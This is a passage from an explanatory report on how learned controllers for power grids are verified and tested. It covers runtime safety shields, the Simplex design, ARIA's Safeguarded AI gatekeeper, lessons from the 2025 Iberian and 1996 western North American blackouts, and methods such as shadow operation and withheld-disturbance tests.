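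Needless interventions can make a system slower to settle. A shield that blocked every action would prevent the network from causing harm, but it would also make the network useless. The drone's shield also relies on measuring how far a command is from a safe one, which is harder when the command is a discrete choice, such as opening line 12 or line 47.

### The Simplex design

Engineers used a similar arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, before neural controllers became common. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simpler verified backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the module has to switch while the state is still recoverable, meaning that the backup could take over and keep the system safe indefinitely.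 Checking only whether the next state is safe isn't enough. Physical systems have inertia, so by the time the system reaches that state, it may be too late to correct the advanced controller's mistake.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) built such a system for a simulated microgrid. A neural network controlled the voltage from a set of solar panels and had to keep it within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power. The team proved the backup safe with a barrier function h, which is positive only in recoverable states.

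Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicts the value of h one period ahead if the network's action goes through. With a period of length η, it switches to the backup if

h + ηh′ + (η²/2)h″ + … − λ ≤ 0,

where h′ and h″ are time derivatives of h and λ is the largest possible error from cutting the series short. It also switches if the state comes too close to the edge of the range in which λ is valid.

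Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after an average of 127.4 periods, and without it the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. The rule therefore acted about nine milliseconds before the violation, early enough to prevent it but not much earlier than necessary. With only the solar panels connected, the trained network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. The module did not intervene in any of the 100 runs of that comparison.

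The network ran on a computer off campus, and the round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, so each of its actions arrived one period late. The delay could affect performance, but it shouldn't have affected safety, because only the check has to run in real time, and the decision module did that inside the simulator, checking each action against the current state.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. Damare and colleagues instead return control to the network once h is far enough above zero that another switch is unlikely in the next few periods. They could choose this rule by judgement, because returning control too early only leads to another switch.

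### A shield tested in Grid2Op

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports the most direct test on a transmission grid. The study used a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op to compare a "flat" policy, which chooses grid actions directly, with a hierarchical one, in which an upper layer chooses a general goal for the grid's topology and a lower layer carries it out. It tested versions of both with and without a shield that simulates one step ahead. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, or less than 17 hours of grid time.

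Malik ran 30 episodes in ordinary conditions and 20 with a line out of service. A peak loading above 1 means a line exceeded its rating.

| Conditions | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Flat policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not reported |
| Ordinary | Flat policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Ordinary | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not reported |
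| Line outage | Flat policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage | Flat policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped the flat policy, especially after an outage. But these results contradict Malik's claim that the shield enforces safety "independent of policy quality or training distribution". With the same kind of shield and outage, the flat policy survived 158 steps and the hierarchical one 200. Random actions, apparently also shielded, did worse than the unshielded flat policy. Even in ordinary conditions, an average of 187.6 steps means that some shielded episodes ended early.

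The peak loading of 1.14 is further evidence against the claim, because the shield was supposed to keep every line within its rating. An outage can overload a line before any controller can act, but outages alone probably didn't cause most of the overloads, since the hierarchical policy's peak averaged only 0.85.

It is also hard to credit the shield with the hierarchical policy's perfect result. The shield blocked an average of 0.25 actions per episode, or five across all 20, so the policy was almost always choosing acceptable actions. Malik doesn't report how the policy performed without the shield after an outage. Twenty episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%.

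A controller that does nothing would have been a useful comparison. On another 14-substation grid, Fabrizio and colleagues' do-nothing baseline lasted 998 steps on average, almost five times Malik's limit. The settings may have differed, but the flat policy could well have been worse than no controller. According to Malik's appendix, the shield replaced each blocked action with doing nothing, and the only other actions available were disconnecting single lines. Some of the shield's benefit may therefore have come from stopping a poor policy from disconnecting lines.

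Malik also ran the controllers on a much larger grid without retraining them. All four versions, including the flat policy without a shield, survived the full 200 steps, so the test was too easy to show whether the shield was necessary. The flat policy's peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the hierarchical policy with a safety filter.

### When every remaining action is unsafe

A one-step shield can approve an action that leaves the grid with no safe move. In the earlier example, the controller proposes opening one of the town's three lines. The shield approves because the other two would carry 90 megawatts each. Demand then jumps by 60 megawatts. Even with the 30 megawatts the plant can add in time, each line would carry 105, and the open line can't be switched back. Rejecting every further action wouldn't prevent the overload.

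The shield approved the action because it checked only whether the next state was within limits, not whether it was recoverable. Let f(x, a, w) be the state that follows x after action a and disturbance w, such as a change in demand. The recoverable states form the largest set R of states within limits such that

for every x in R, some action a keeps f(x, a, w) in R for every disturbance w in the stated range.

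In the example, the state with one line open is outside R but within limits. Malik acknowledges the problem and suggests looking several steps ahead, especially because overloads can take time to spread.

Looking a fixed number of steps ahead only postpones the problem, unless the plan ends somewhere the grid can stay safely. Mehmood and colleagues solve this by always keeping a complete safe plan in reserve. At each step:

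1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. A backup planner adds a sequence of further commands to follow it.
3. The decision module checks that the whole sequence is safe under every disturbance in the stated range, and that repeating the last command forever would also be safe.
4. If so, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If not, or if the check runs out of time, it carries out the next command in the sequence it stored earlier.

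The proof is by induction. The system starts with a safe plan. At each step, the module either replaces that plan with another safe one or carries out its next command. The rest of a safe plan is still safe, so the module always has a safe plan, even if both the controller and the planner are faulty. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks acting alone caused a collision, but with this design the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

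In the town, this check would stop the controller from opening the line if the check allowed for a 60-megawatt jump. With all three lines in service and 30 more megawatts from the plant, each line would carry only 70 megawatts after the jump.

The shield's decision depends on the range of disturbances it allows for. With one line open, the town can absorb a jump in demand of up to 50 megawatts, so a shield that allows for 40 would approve the action and one that allows for 60 would reject it. Allowing for 60 every evening would also stop the controller from helping the neighbouring grid on the many evenings when demand hardly changes.

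Longer checks also take more computing. Suppose the shield has to cover one hour, or 12 steps, on the 118-bus competition grid, which has 186 lines. For each backup plan, it has to simulate 2,232 cases if one line might fail at any step, and about 2.5 million if two might fail. Each case takes up to 12 power-flow calculations.

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan instead of checking just one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the filter passes the controller's action unchanged if some plan leads safely from it to a terminal set, a group of states in which a simple controller can keep the system indefinitely. Otherwise it changes the action as little as possible. The terminal set can be small, because the plan only has to reach it by the end. But the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and this problem becomes nonconvex and much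 harder when the system's equations are nonlinear, as the AC power-flow equations are. Line switching also adds yes-or-no choices. Simulating one fixed backup policy takes less computation, but this check rejects actions that a different plan would have made safe.

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) also allows for an imperfect model of the system. The filter plans for a range of possible states around the predicted one, and the range widens with each step. A longer plan can reach a more distant terminal set but must leave more room for error.

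### No safe way to stop

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could land, and a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervened. A power grid has no equivalent, because stopping it would cause a blackout. Doing nothing is not a safe fallback either, as Fabrizio and colleagues' passive baseline showed.

Disconnecting some customers is the closest substitute for a safe fallback, because it usually relieves overloaded lines. But a shield that did this whenever it was unsure would cause the outages it was meant to prevent, so a fair test would have to count the customers it disconnects. Disconnecting customers can also make excessive voltage worse, since voltage tends to rise when load falls. Handing control to a dispatcher works only if the dispatcher has minutes to act.

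The microgrid had a good fallback because a conventional device could already do the same job, though more slowly. A transmission grid that has just lost two lines may need an unusual combination of switching and redispatch. A backup controller that could reliably find that combination would be nearly as hard to build and verify as the learned one.

Some failures, such as a frequency collapse, are also too fast for a check that runs every five minutes. The shield can only prepare the grid to survive them, by approving an action only if it leaves the grid N-1 secure against line losses. Even without a demand forecast, this rule would have stopped the controller from opening the town's line, because losing one of the remaining two would put 180 megawatts on the last. Checking the rule on the competition grid would take 186 extra calculations per action. Faster equipment, such as protection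 relays and automatic frequency control, has to respond during the failure itself, and the shield is useful only if its grid model represents that equipment correctly.

### ARIA's gatekeeper for the grid

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, had a more ambitious plan for trusted checks on AI. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with £59 million over four years. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave grid balancing as a possible use for a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so a small improvement could save a lot of money.

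*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, describes the gatekeeper as a process that starts before deployment. AI systems help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification, and people audit both. Other AI systems train a controller and search for a proof that, for every starting condition in a stated family, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p. A small, formally verified program then checks the proof.

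In one example, the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Operating records don't include what would have happened if the controller had done nothing, so this probability has to come from the model.

Dalrymple also proposed proving that a network is safe when combined with a runtime check and a backup controller, as in Mehmood and colleagues' design. This could be easier than proving that the network is safe on its own, because the proof by induction doesn't depend on how the network behaves.

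The programme's grid project, SAGEflex at the University of Oxford, ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and worked on coordinating millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries (University of Oxford, *SAGEflex*). A central operator can't calculate and send instructions to that many devices, so the team used reinforcement learning to train many separate policies. Project leader Thomas Morstyn called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" (University of Oxford, *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*). The team planned a graded set of test problems, a software platform for training and testing, and an extension of the platform to support the gatekeeper process.

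*ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL Oxford, lists two key outputs: a training method called GradMAP and a learned controller that adjusts the power use of AI data centres to help stabilise grid frequency. The laboratory's *Power Systems Control* explains that GradMAP calculates how far the policies' actions would violate the network's limits and uses the result to correct them, and that it can train more than 1,000 policies in minutes. The laboratory calls these policies safe, but correcting violations during training doesn't guarantee that none will occur later, so GradMAP is not a substitute for a gatekeeper.

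By the time SAGEflex ended, ARIA had cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. It did so in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the capabilities that ARIA had planned to fund. ARIA redirected the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

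ARIA then moved its applications work to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems but allowed existing projects to finish. It has since put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure. Some of this work could still benefit grids. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, partly because power grids now use the internet to send signals that once had their own wires.

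Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason for the change in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper process has become less likely. The thesis still names grid balancing as a possible use, and describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers would certify as one system. It also acknowledges that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and suggests training a second network to supply a certificate that is easier to check. ARIA doesn't list a failed grid trial among its reasons for the change, and it cancelled the funding round that might have paid for a grid trial.

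## Do grid models contain the failures that matter?

A search can find only the failures that its simulator can produce. A proof covers only the behaviour that its equations describe, and most runtime shields use a model to predict what an action will do. The first major disagreement about verifying learned controllers is therefore over how much of the real danger is missing from grid models. An operating record doesn't depend on a model, but it contains few failures.

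A model of the town with three lines could be wrong in several ways. If it rates a line at 100 megawatts but the real line disconnects at 95, it has a wrong parameter, which an engineer can correct by measuring. If it treats voltage as constant, it omits some of the physics, and no choice of parameters will make it produce a voltage collapse. Engineers usually know about such simplifications because they chose them. Equipment that belongs to somebody else is harder to account for. A factory in the town might switch itself off whenever the voltage dips, and the grid operator might not find out until that happened.

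### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. According to Digital Substation's summary of the panel's final report, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal 5,900. By all of the operators' calculations, the grid had been N-1 secure that morning, meaning it could withstand the loss of any single component.

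Excessive voltage caused the blackout. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage unless generators and devices called shunt reactors absorb it. Shortly before the blackout, French and Spanish operators had damped a series of oscillations, or slow swings of power across the grid. Their measures also left some lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose but stayed within its permitted range. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives most of the sequence that followed, and Digital Substation gives the time of the full blackout.

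| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All AC lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

The collapse took about 90 seconds from the first, smaller losses of generation at 12:32. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators.

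The panel found no single root cause. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output and didn't respond to voltage. When they cut their output, they also absorbed less reactive power. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use.

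The safety margin was also very small. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators could switch off at 435 or 440. Digital Substation reports at least ten generator trips that happened earlier than the rules allowed, and a mass disconnection of solar installations below one megawatt, whose output the distribution companies couldn't see in real time.

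ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) explains that the panel called the event the first of its kind because no earlier blackout in the continental European grid had involved a cascade of generators disconnecting as the voltage rose. The automatic defences, which were designed for other emergencies, disconnected customers. This helps when frequency is falling but tends to raise the voltage.

Investigators had trouble reconstructing the event. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. Digital Substation adds that there were too few phasor measurement units (recorders with precisely synchronised clocks) to fully reconstruct the earlier oscillations. Anyone simulating those minutes therefore has only an incomplete record to check the results against.

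### Which tests could have included it

A Grid2Op test like the 2020 challenge, in which the environment controlled voltage itself, would almost certainly have missed the Iberian voltage failure. Scoring a failure search by the gap between each line's rating and its load would have made the failure even harder to find, because that score steers the search towards heavily loaded lines, whereas the Iberian voltage rose as lines became lightly loaded.

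Training has the same bias. A controller rewarded for relieving lines will tend to move the grid towards light loading, where a simulator without voltage limits shows no danger. A shield that checks only line loading would allow each step.

Proofs that use the AC equations do cover voltage, but they must use the right limit. On a 400-kilovolt network, the usual upper limit of 1.1 pu is 440 kilovolts. A certificate that the voltage never exceeds 1.1 pu would therefore allow 436 kilovolts, at which some Spanish generators could already have switched off. European rules for classifying incidents would have been no better as a specification, because they count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds, according to the section of the final report that gruizlegal (2026) reprints in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL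 (ENTSO-E)*.

Tests of frequency control might also have been reassuring. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, reported that the grid had more inertia that day than ENTSO-E recommends. Inertia, which comes from heavy spinning machines, slows changes in frequency. Red Eléctrica had a stake in the findings, but the panel also blamed voltage control.

A dynamic simulation, which follows the grid through fractions of a second, could have produced the cascade if it had included how each plant controlled its reactive power and the voltage at which each one actually disconnected. The physics is already understood, but the data are hard to get right, because a tester who assumed that every generator followed the rules would have entered the wrong settings for those that didn't.

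A controller that acts every five minutes would have made at most one decision during the collapse, so a useful test would have to check whether its earlier decisions left enough reactive power in reserve.

### A stable simulation of the 1996 outage

Planners have seen a model miss a major failure. On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four parts and 7.49 million customers lost power. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the same sequence of events with the region's standard planning data, but the simulated grid stayed stable.

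The real outage began when a line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree. About five minutes later, thirteen generators at the McNary hydropower plant began to disconnect because their protection malfunctioned. Power then swung back and forth between regions, and the swings grew until the lines between Oregon and California disconnected. In the simulation, the swings died away, the voltage didn't decay, and the frequency dipped only 60% as far as it did in the recorded data.

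Kosterev and colleagues had to make five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

- They replaced a simplified model of a long direct-current line with a detailed one, because the real line's controls had amplified the swings.
- They added automatic generation control, which raises the output of selected plants to restore frequency. Planners usually left it out of such simulations, but here it put more load on lines that were already under stress.
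- They stopped large steam turbines from raising their output immediately, since the real ones can take minutes.
- They added the voltage controls of several power plants near McNary.
- They represented part of the demand as electric motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

With these changes, the simulated swings had damping of 0% at first, −2.62% after the automatic control acted and −6.35% just before the break-up. The recorded values were 0%, −2.66% and −7.62%. Negative damping means the swings grow.

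This is a close match, but it doesn't show that the corrected model would have predicted a different outage. Kosterev and colleagues already knew the outcome, and they adjusted the loads because the simulation still had too much damping after the other four changes. For anyone testing a learned controller, the most worrying omission is the automatic generation control. Engineers had designed it to help the grid recover, and a simulation without it couldn't show how it affected this outage.

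### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Data centres now create a similar gap. Their computers are sensitive to voltage, so when a fault occurs nearby, the data centre's protection may switch them to batteries and backup generators. The computers keep running, but the grid suddenly loses the demand. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* describes how, in July 2024, a failed component on one 230-kilovolt line caused six brief faults in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared every fault correctly, but the grid still lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load, which operators had not anticipated. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and they had to switch out equipment to lower it.

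Larger losses have followed. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026, data centres on PJM, a grid in the eastern US, cut their demand by 3,000 megawatts within seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, has analysed many such events since 2022 and acknowledges in a board paper (NERC, 2026) that planning studies did not predict them.

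NERC surveyed the industry after an alert in September 2025. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* cites NERC's report on the answers, which found that modelling tools couldn't predict how 25,504 of 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load (77%) would respond to a disturbance. Planners therefore don't know how much of that 77% would disconnect.

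N-1 tests of a learned controller may therefore simulate the wrong event. A simulator that replays recorded demand will remove a line and leave every customer connected. On the real grid, the fault that removes the line might also disconnect 1,500 megawatts of load, and the best response to losing both may be quite different from the best response to losing the line alone.

### Several learned controllers on one grid

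A model can also be wrong about how other operators behave, particularly if they adopt learned controllers too. Suppose the voltage at a substation between two grids falls to 0.89 pu, and each grid's controller responds by raising it by 0.12 pu. Either controller alone would bring the voltage to 1.01 pu, so both pass their individual tests. If they act at the same time, the voltage rises to 1.13 pu, above the limit.

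*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, studies a more abstract version of this problem. In its game, some players generate power and others buy it for consumers. Each player has its own payoff, but all receive a large penalty if total supply and demand don't match. One randomly chosen player at a time may change its decision. Players usually pick an option with a high payoff but occasionally pick a bad one.

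"AI-enabled" players could choose from every option, while the others could only make small changes to their current decision. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each level of adoption, from one AI-enabled player of each type to twelve. With few AI-enabled players, the total payoff rose and stayed high. As their number grew, more runs dropped into a much worse state and stayed there. A player with every option available could occasionally make a very large mistake, and the next player often couldn't compensate for it.

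In this model, restricting the AI-enabled players to small changes kept the system stable, but the gap between the total payoff and its maximum settled at about 60 times the gap in the best runs. Giving AI-enabled players other advantages, such as faster decisions or more reliable communications, didn't cause the same decline.

These results are weak evidence about real grids. The game doesn't calculate the power flow on any line, and it contains no trained controllers, since "AI" only means a longer list of options. Tapia and colleagues also couldn't fully reproduce the published model they started from. Their version, in which every player has all the options, already tended to drop into the worse state. RAND later described the work as thousands of simulations of "a working power grid", which overstates how realistic the game is. But the basic point holds, because testing one controller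 while everyone else's behaviour is held fixed cannot reveal a failure that comes from several controllers acting together.

### Checking models against recorded disturbances

Defenders of simulation reply that engineers can find and fix a model's errors. The main method is to replay a real disturbance. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes how an engineer picks a suitable event, reconstructs the state of the grid just before it, simulates what followed and compares the result with observations. The paper warns that without regular comparison, small errors in many components add up and models drift away from the real grid. After the 1996 outage, western power plants had to undergo performance tests and update their results every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

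Replaying a disturbance can detect any model error that mattered in that disturbance, including missing physics and equipment that nobody had listed. This is how Kosterev and colleagues found all five of the errors they reported. Replaying can't check parts of the model that the disturbance never exercised. A generator's overvoltage relay has no effect on the recordings until the voltage is high enough to trip it, so a model could match the recordings for years with the wrong relay setting. Replaying also can't check how the grid behaves under switching patterns that operators never tried.

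A good match to a recording can also be misleading. If a simulation has too much damping, the engineer might change the modeled loads or the generators' controls, and either change could reproduce the recording. The two corrected models might then predict different responses to the next disturbance.

Engineers need recordings of large loads, but Felter's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* lists limited recording among the gaps that NERC found. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* asked transmission companies to install fault recorders at data centres and asked planners to collect the facilities' protection settings. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

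NERC also recommended testing new data centres by moving the voltage up and down by at least 10% where possible. This would catch some badly chosen settings without waiting for a fault. But the voltage fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 pu during the July 2024 faults, and a 10% test wouldn't reveal how a facility responds to a dip that deep.

### Varying the parameters and the simulator

If engineers don't know a setting, they can test the controller over the full range of values the setting might have. Slides from a conference held by NERC (2026) give ranges for one manufacturer's data-centre backup systems. The voltage at which a system stops drawing power from the grid can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.85 pu, with a delay of 0.003 to 0.2 seconds. If a fault pulled the voltage down to 0.4 pu for 0.05 seconds, the data centre would disconnect with the shortest delay but stay connected with the longest.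 The rate at which it returns to the grid also varies, so full demand could take one second or about five minutes to come back. If the controller copes with all of these cases, engineers don't need to know the true settings.

The tester has to decide which settings vary together. Suppose 30 data centres draw 50 megawatts each, and each has a 10% chance of having a setting that makes it disconnect during a fault. If the settings are independent, a fault will disconnect about 150 megawatts on average, and the chance of losing all 1,500 megawatts is 10⁻³⁰. If all 30 use the same equipment with the same factory setting, that chance is 10%. Random sampling would find the large loss only in the second case, even though each facility has the same 10% chance in both.

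Varying a simulator's parameters works well when their values are wrong, but it can't add a missing mechanism. A simulator that holds voltage constant can't reproduce the Iberian cascade, however widely we vary its line ratings. Wider parameter ranges also make proofs looser, as they did for loads.

Running the controller in several simulators can expose some missing mechanisms, provided that at least one simulator includes what another omits. If a plan works in Grid2Op but fails in a dynamic simulation, the difference may reveal a voltage problem or a control that one program leaves out. The comparison can also expose programming errors and solvers that converge to the wrong solution.

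Agreement between simulators is less informative, because they often share data. The standard model of 1996 used data from individual utilities, and any program that read the same data would have simulated steam turbines that responded too quickly. Kosterev and colleagues corrected the result by changing the models and data rather than the program. Similarly, any simulator that assumed generators followed the Spanish rules would have kept the non-compliant ones connected too long.

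The most practical use of a second simulator may be to replay the actions that a learned controller chooses most often in a detailed dynamic model, with protection settings collected from the actual equipment. Before the blackout in Spain, such a replay could have shown whether relieving the lines left the voltage too close to the level at which large generators disconnect. It would still have missed the small solar installations unless the model included them.

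## Can the tests used for forecasts be used for controllers?

The second major disagreement is over whether meteorologists' methods for testing learned forecasts would also work for learned controllers. Sceptics point out that a control action, unlike a forecast, changes what happens.

Tomorrow's temperature will be the same whether the forecast was 30 °C or 40 °C, so either forecast can be checked against it. Grid operators' actions change what happens next, so they see only the outcome of the action they took. Forecasts can also affect outcomes. A hurricane forecast can reduce the damage because people board up their windows, so forecasters score wind speed, which the forecast doesn't change. Engineers can't avoid the problem this way, because a controller's purpose is to change the quantities on which they judge it.

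Long records are less useful for controllers than for forecasters. The physics of the atmosphere is the same as it was in 1979, but grids keep changing, and old logs contain little of the switching that a learned controller would do. NESO, Britain's system operator, found that trials of topology optimisation had not moved beyond test environments or limited support in control rooms. Past days can still supply realistic starting points. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) compares overloads before and after optimisation at single moments from historic days on two European grids. The improvement is a grid model's estimate, since nobody can rerun the day. It varies greatly between moments on the same grid.

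Of the tests used for forecasts, comparison with a physics-based method transfers best to controllers, but only in a simulator. Engineers can simulate the same week with a learned controller, with a program that simulates every option, and with a controller that does nothing. Only one of them can run a real grid at a time, so they can't be compared there under identical conditions.

### What shadow operation can show

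A utility could run a new controller alongside the existing one without carrying out the new controller's commands. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this shadow mode, and places it after simulator tests and before a limited trial in which the policy controls part of the system. Shadow mode can reveal software faults, late outputs and commands that break operating rules, at no risk to customers, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the utility had carried out the new controller's commands.

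Suppose that on 100 evenings the controller advises switching a line and the dispatchers order redispatch instead. The log would contain the outcomes of redispatch, but not the outcomes that switching would have produced, which are also needed to compare the two actions.

| Action | Evenings without an overload | Evenings with an overload |
|---|---|---|
| Redispatch, which the dispatchers ordered | 95 | 5 |
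| Switching, which the controller advised | Unknown | Unknown |

The log would look the same whether switching lines would have prevented all five overloads or caused 100. Off-policy evaluation can't fill in the second row either if dispatchers never do so in these conditions.

Evenings on which the controller and the dispatchers agree do provide some evidence. Suppose they agreed on another 900 evenings, two of which had overloads. If what happens on one evening doesn't affect the next, the controller's overload rate over all 1,000 evenings is between 0.2% and 10.2%, while the dispatchers' rate was 0.7%. The controller's rate could be less than a third of the dispatchers' or nearly 15 times as high. The range narrows only if the controller agrees with the dispatchers more often, which also leaves it less room to improve on them.

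In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) use shadow mode to train an agent. The agent learns from a conventional controller's actions and estimates in which states it would outperform that controller. The estimate could help a utility choose where to begin a limited trial, but it remains a prediction until the agent acts in those states.

### Scoring a controller's predictions and alarms

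Many controllers predict the effect of an action before choosing it, and engineers can score those predictions as they would a weather forecast. The controller in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), for example, uses a neural network to predict the risk of overload after each candidate action.

Suppose a controller predicts that opening one of the town's three lines will leave 90 megawatts on each of the others. The operator opens it, and the meters show 97 on one and 83 on the other. The total is right, but the model wrongly treats the lines as identical, and its error of 7 megawatts would matter on a line rated for 100. Engineers can score a predicted range of flows with the continuous ranked probability score and a predicted probability of overload with the Brier score.

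This works in shadow mode too, because engineers can use the controller's model to predict the effect of the dispatcher's next action. Advisory tools provide similar evidence. With the Dutch tool that Viebahn and colleagues describe, engineers can compare the line loading predicted for the operators' chosen plan with the next day's measurements. They would have to repeat the calculation with the actual demand and weather to separate errors in the grid model from errors in the day-ahead forecast.

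However, a good score on the dispatchers' actions can overstate how accurate the predictions are for actions the controller chooses. A controller that picks the action with the lowest predicted loading from a long list will tend to pick one whose loading it has underestimated. If 1,000 actions would result in the same loading and the prediction errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the loading after the chosen action will be about 6.5 points higher than predicted, on average. Engineers therefore need a separate score for actions the controller selected, which requires carrying some of them out.

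Some errors can be detected without measurements. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) score predicted voltages by how far they violate power balance at each bus. An exact solution scores zero, but a prediction can also score zero and still be wrong about the real grid if the model has the wrong line data.

Alarms need to be tested on the hours when they sounded as well as the hours when an overload occurred. Testing them only on overloads can favor alarms that sound too often, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose 20 overloads occur in 10,000 hours. One alarm sounds in 5,000 of those hours and precedes all 20 overloads. Another sounds in 40 hours and precedes 16. A tester who looks only at the overloads would prefer the first alarm, although only 0.4% of its warnings were correct, compared with 40%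 for the second.

Acting on an alarm spoils the test. If dispatchers respond to the second alarm and prevent 15 of the 16 overloads it warned of, only one of its 40 warnings will appear correct, and it will have preceded only one of the five overloads left in the log. A very useful alarm would therefore look almost worthless. Engineers can partly avoid this by hiding the alarm from dispatchers during the test, though dispatchers will still prevent some overloads on their own. A better solution is to have the controller predict the flow that will follow the action actually taken, because engineers can score that prediction whether or not anyone prevented an overload.

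### A withheld-disturbance test

A policy's success on new test cases is weak evidence that it can handle unprecedented ones if the test cases resemble those it was trained on. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* that a random split between training and test data doesn't test extrapolation, because both parts can contain equally extreme events. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) tests its policy on three samples of 100 new scenarios. This is a good check for memorisation, but a policy could pass it and still fail on a new kind of outage.

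The withheld-cyclone experiment suggests a stricter test. On the 118-bus competition grid, which has three regions, the withheld class could be every case in which two lines in the same region are out at once. Engineers would train four versions of the policy, each several times from different random starting weights:

- The full version trains on double outages in every region.
- The all-removed version never trains on a double outage.
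- The one-region version trains on double outages everywhere except region A.
- The random-removal version keeps double outages but loses as much training data as the all-removed version.

All four would then face the same double outages in region A, at the same levels of demand. The main measure would be the share of outages after which every customer still has power a day later. Engineers would also record peak line loading and the error in the policy's own flow predictions, to see whether either gave warning of a failure. They would compare the results with those from doing nothing and from a program that simulates every action. Scores on ordinary weeks would show whether a standard test could have revealed the difference.

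| Result in region A | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All four versions do well, but doing nothing fails | The policy can handle these outages without having trained on them |
| Only the all-removed version does badly | The policy needs examples of double outages, but examples from other regions are enough |
| The all-removed and one-region versions do badly | The policy needs examples from the same region |
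| The random-removal version also does badly | The smaller amount of training data explains at least part of the failure |
| All four versions do badly | The training method is inadequate or, if the simulating program fails too, the outages may be impossible to survive |

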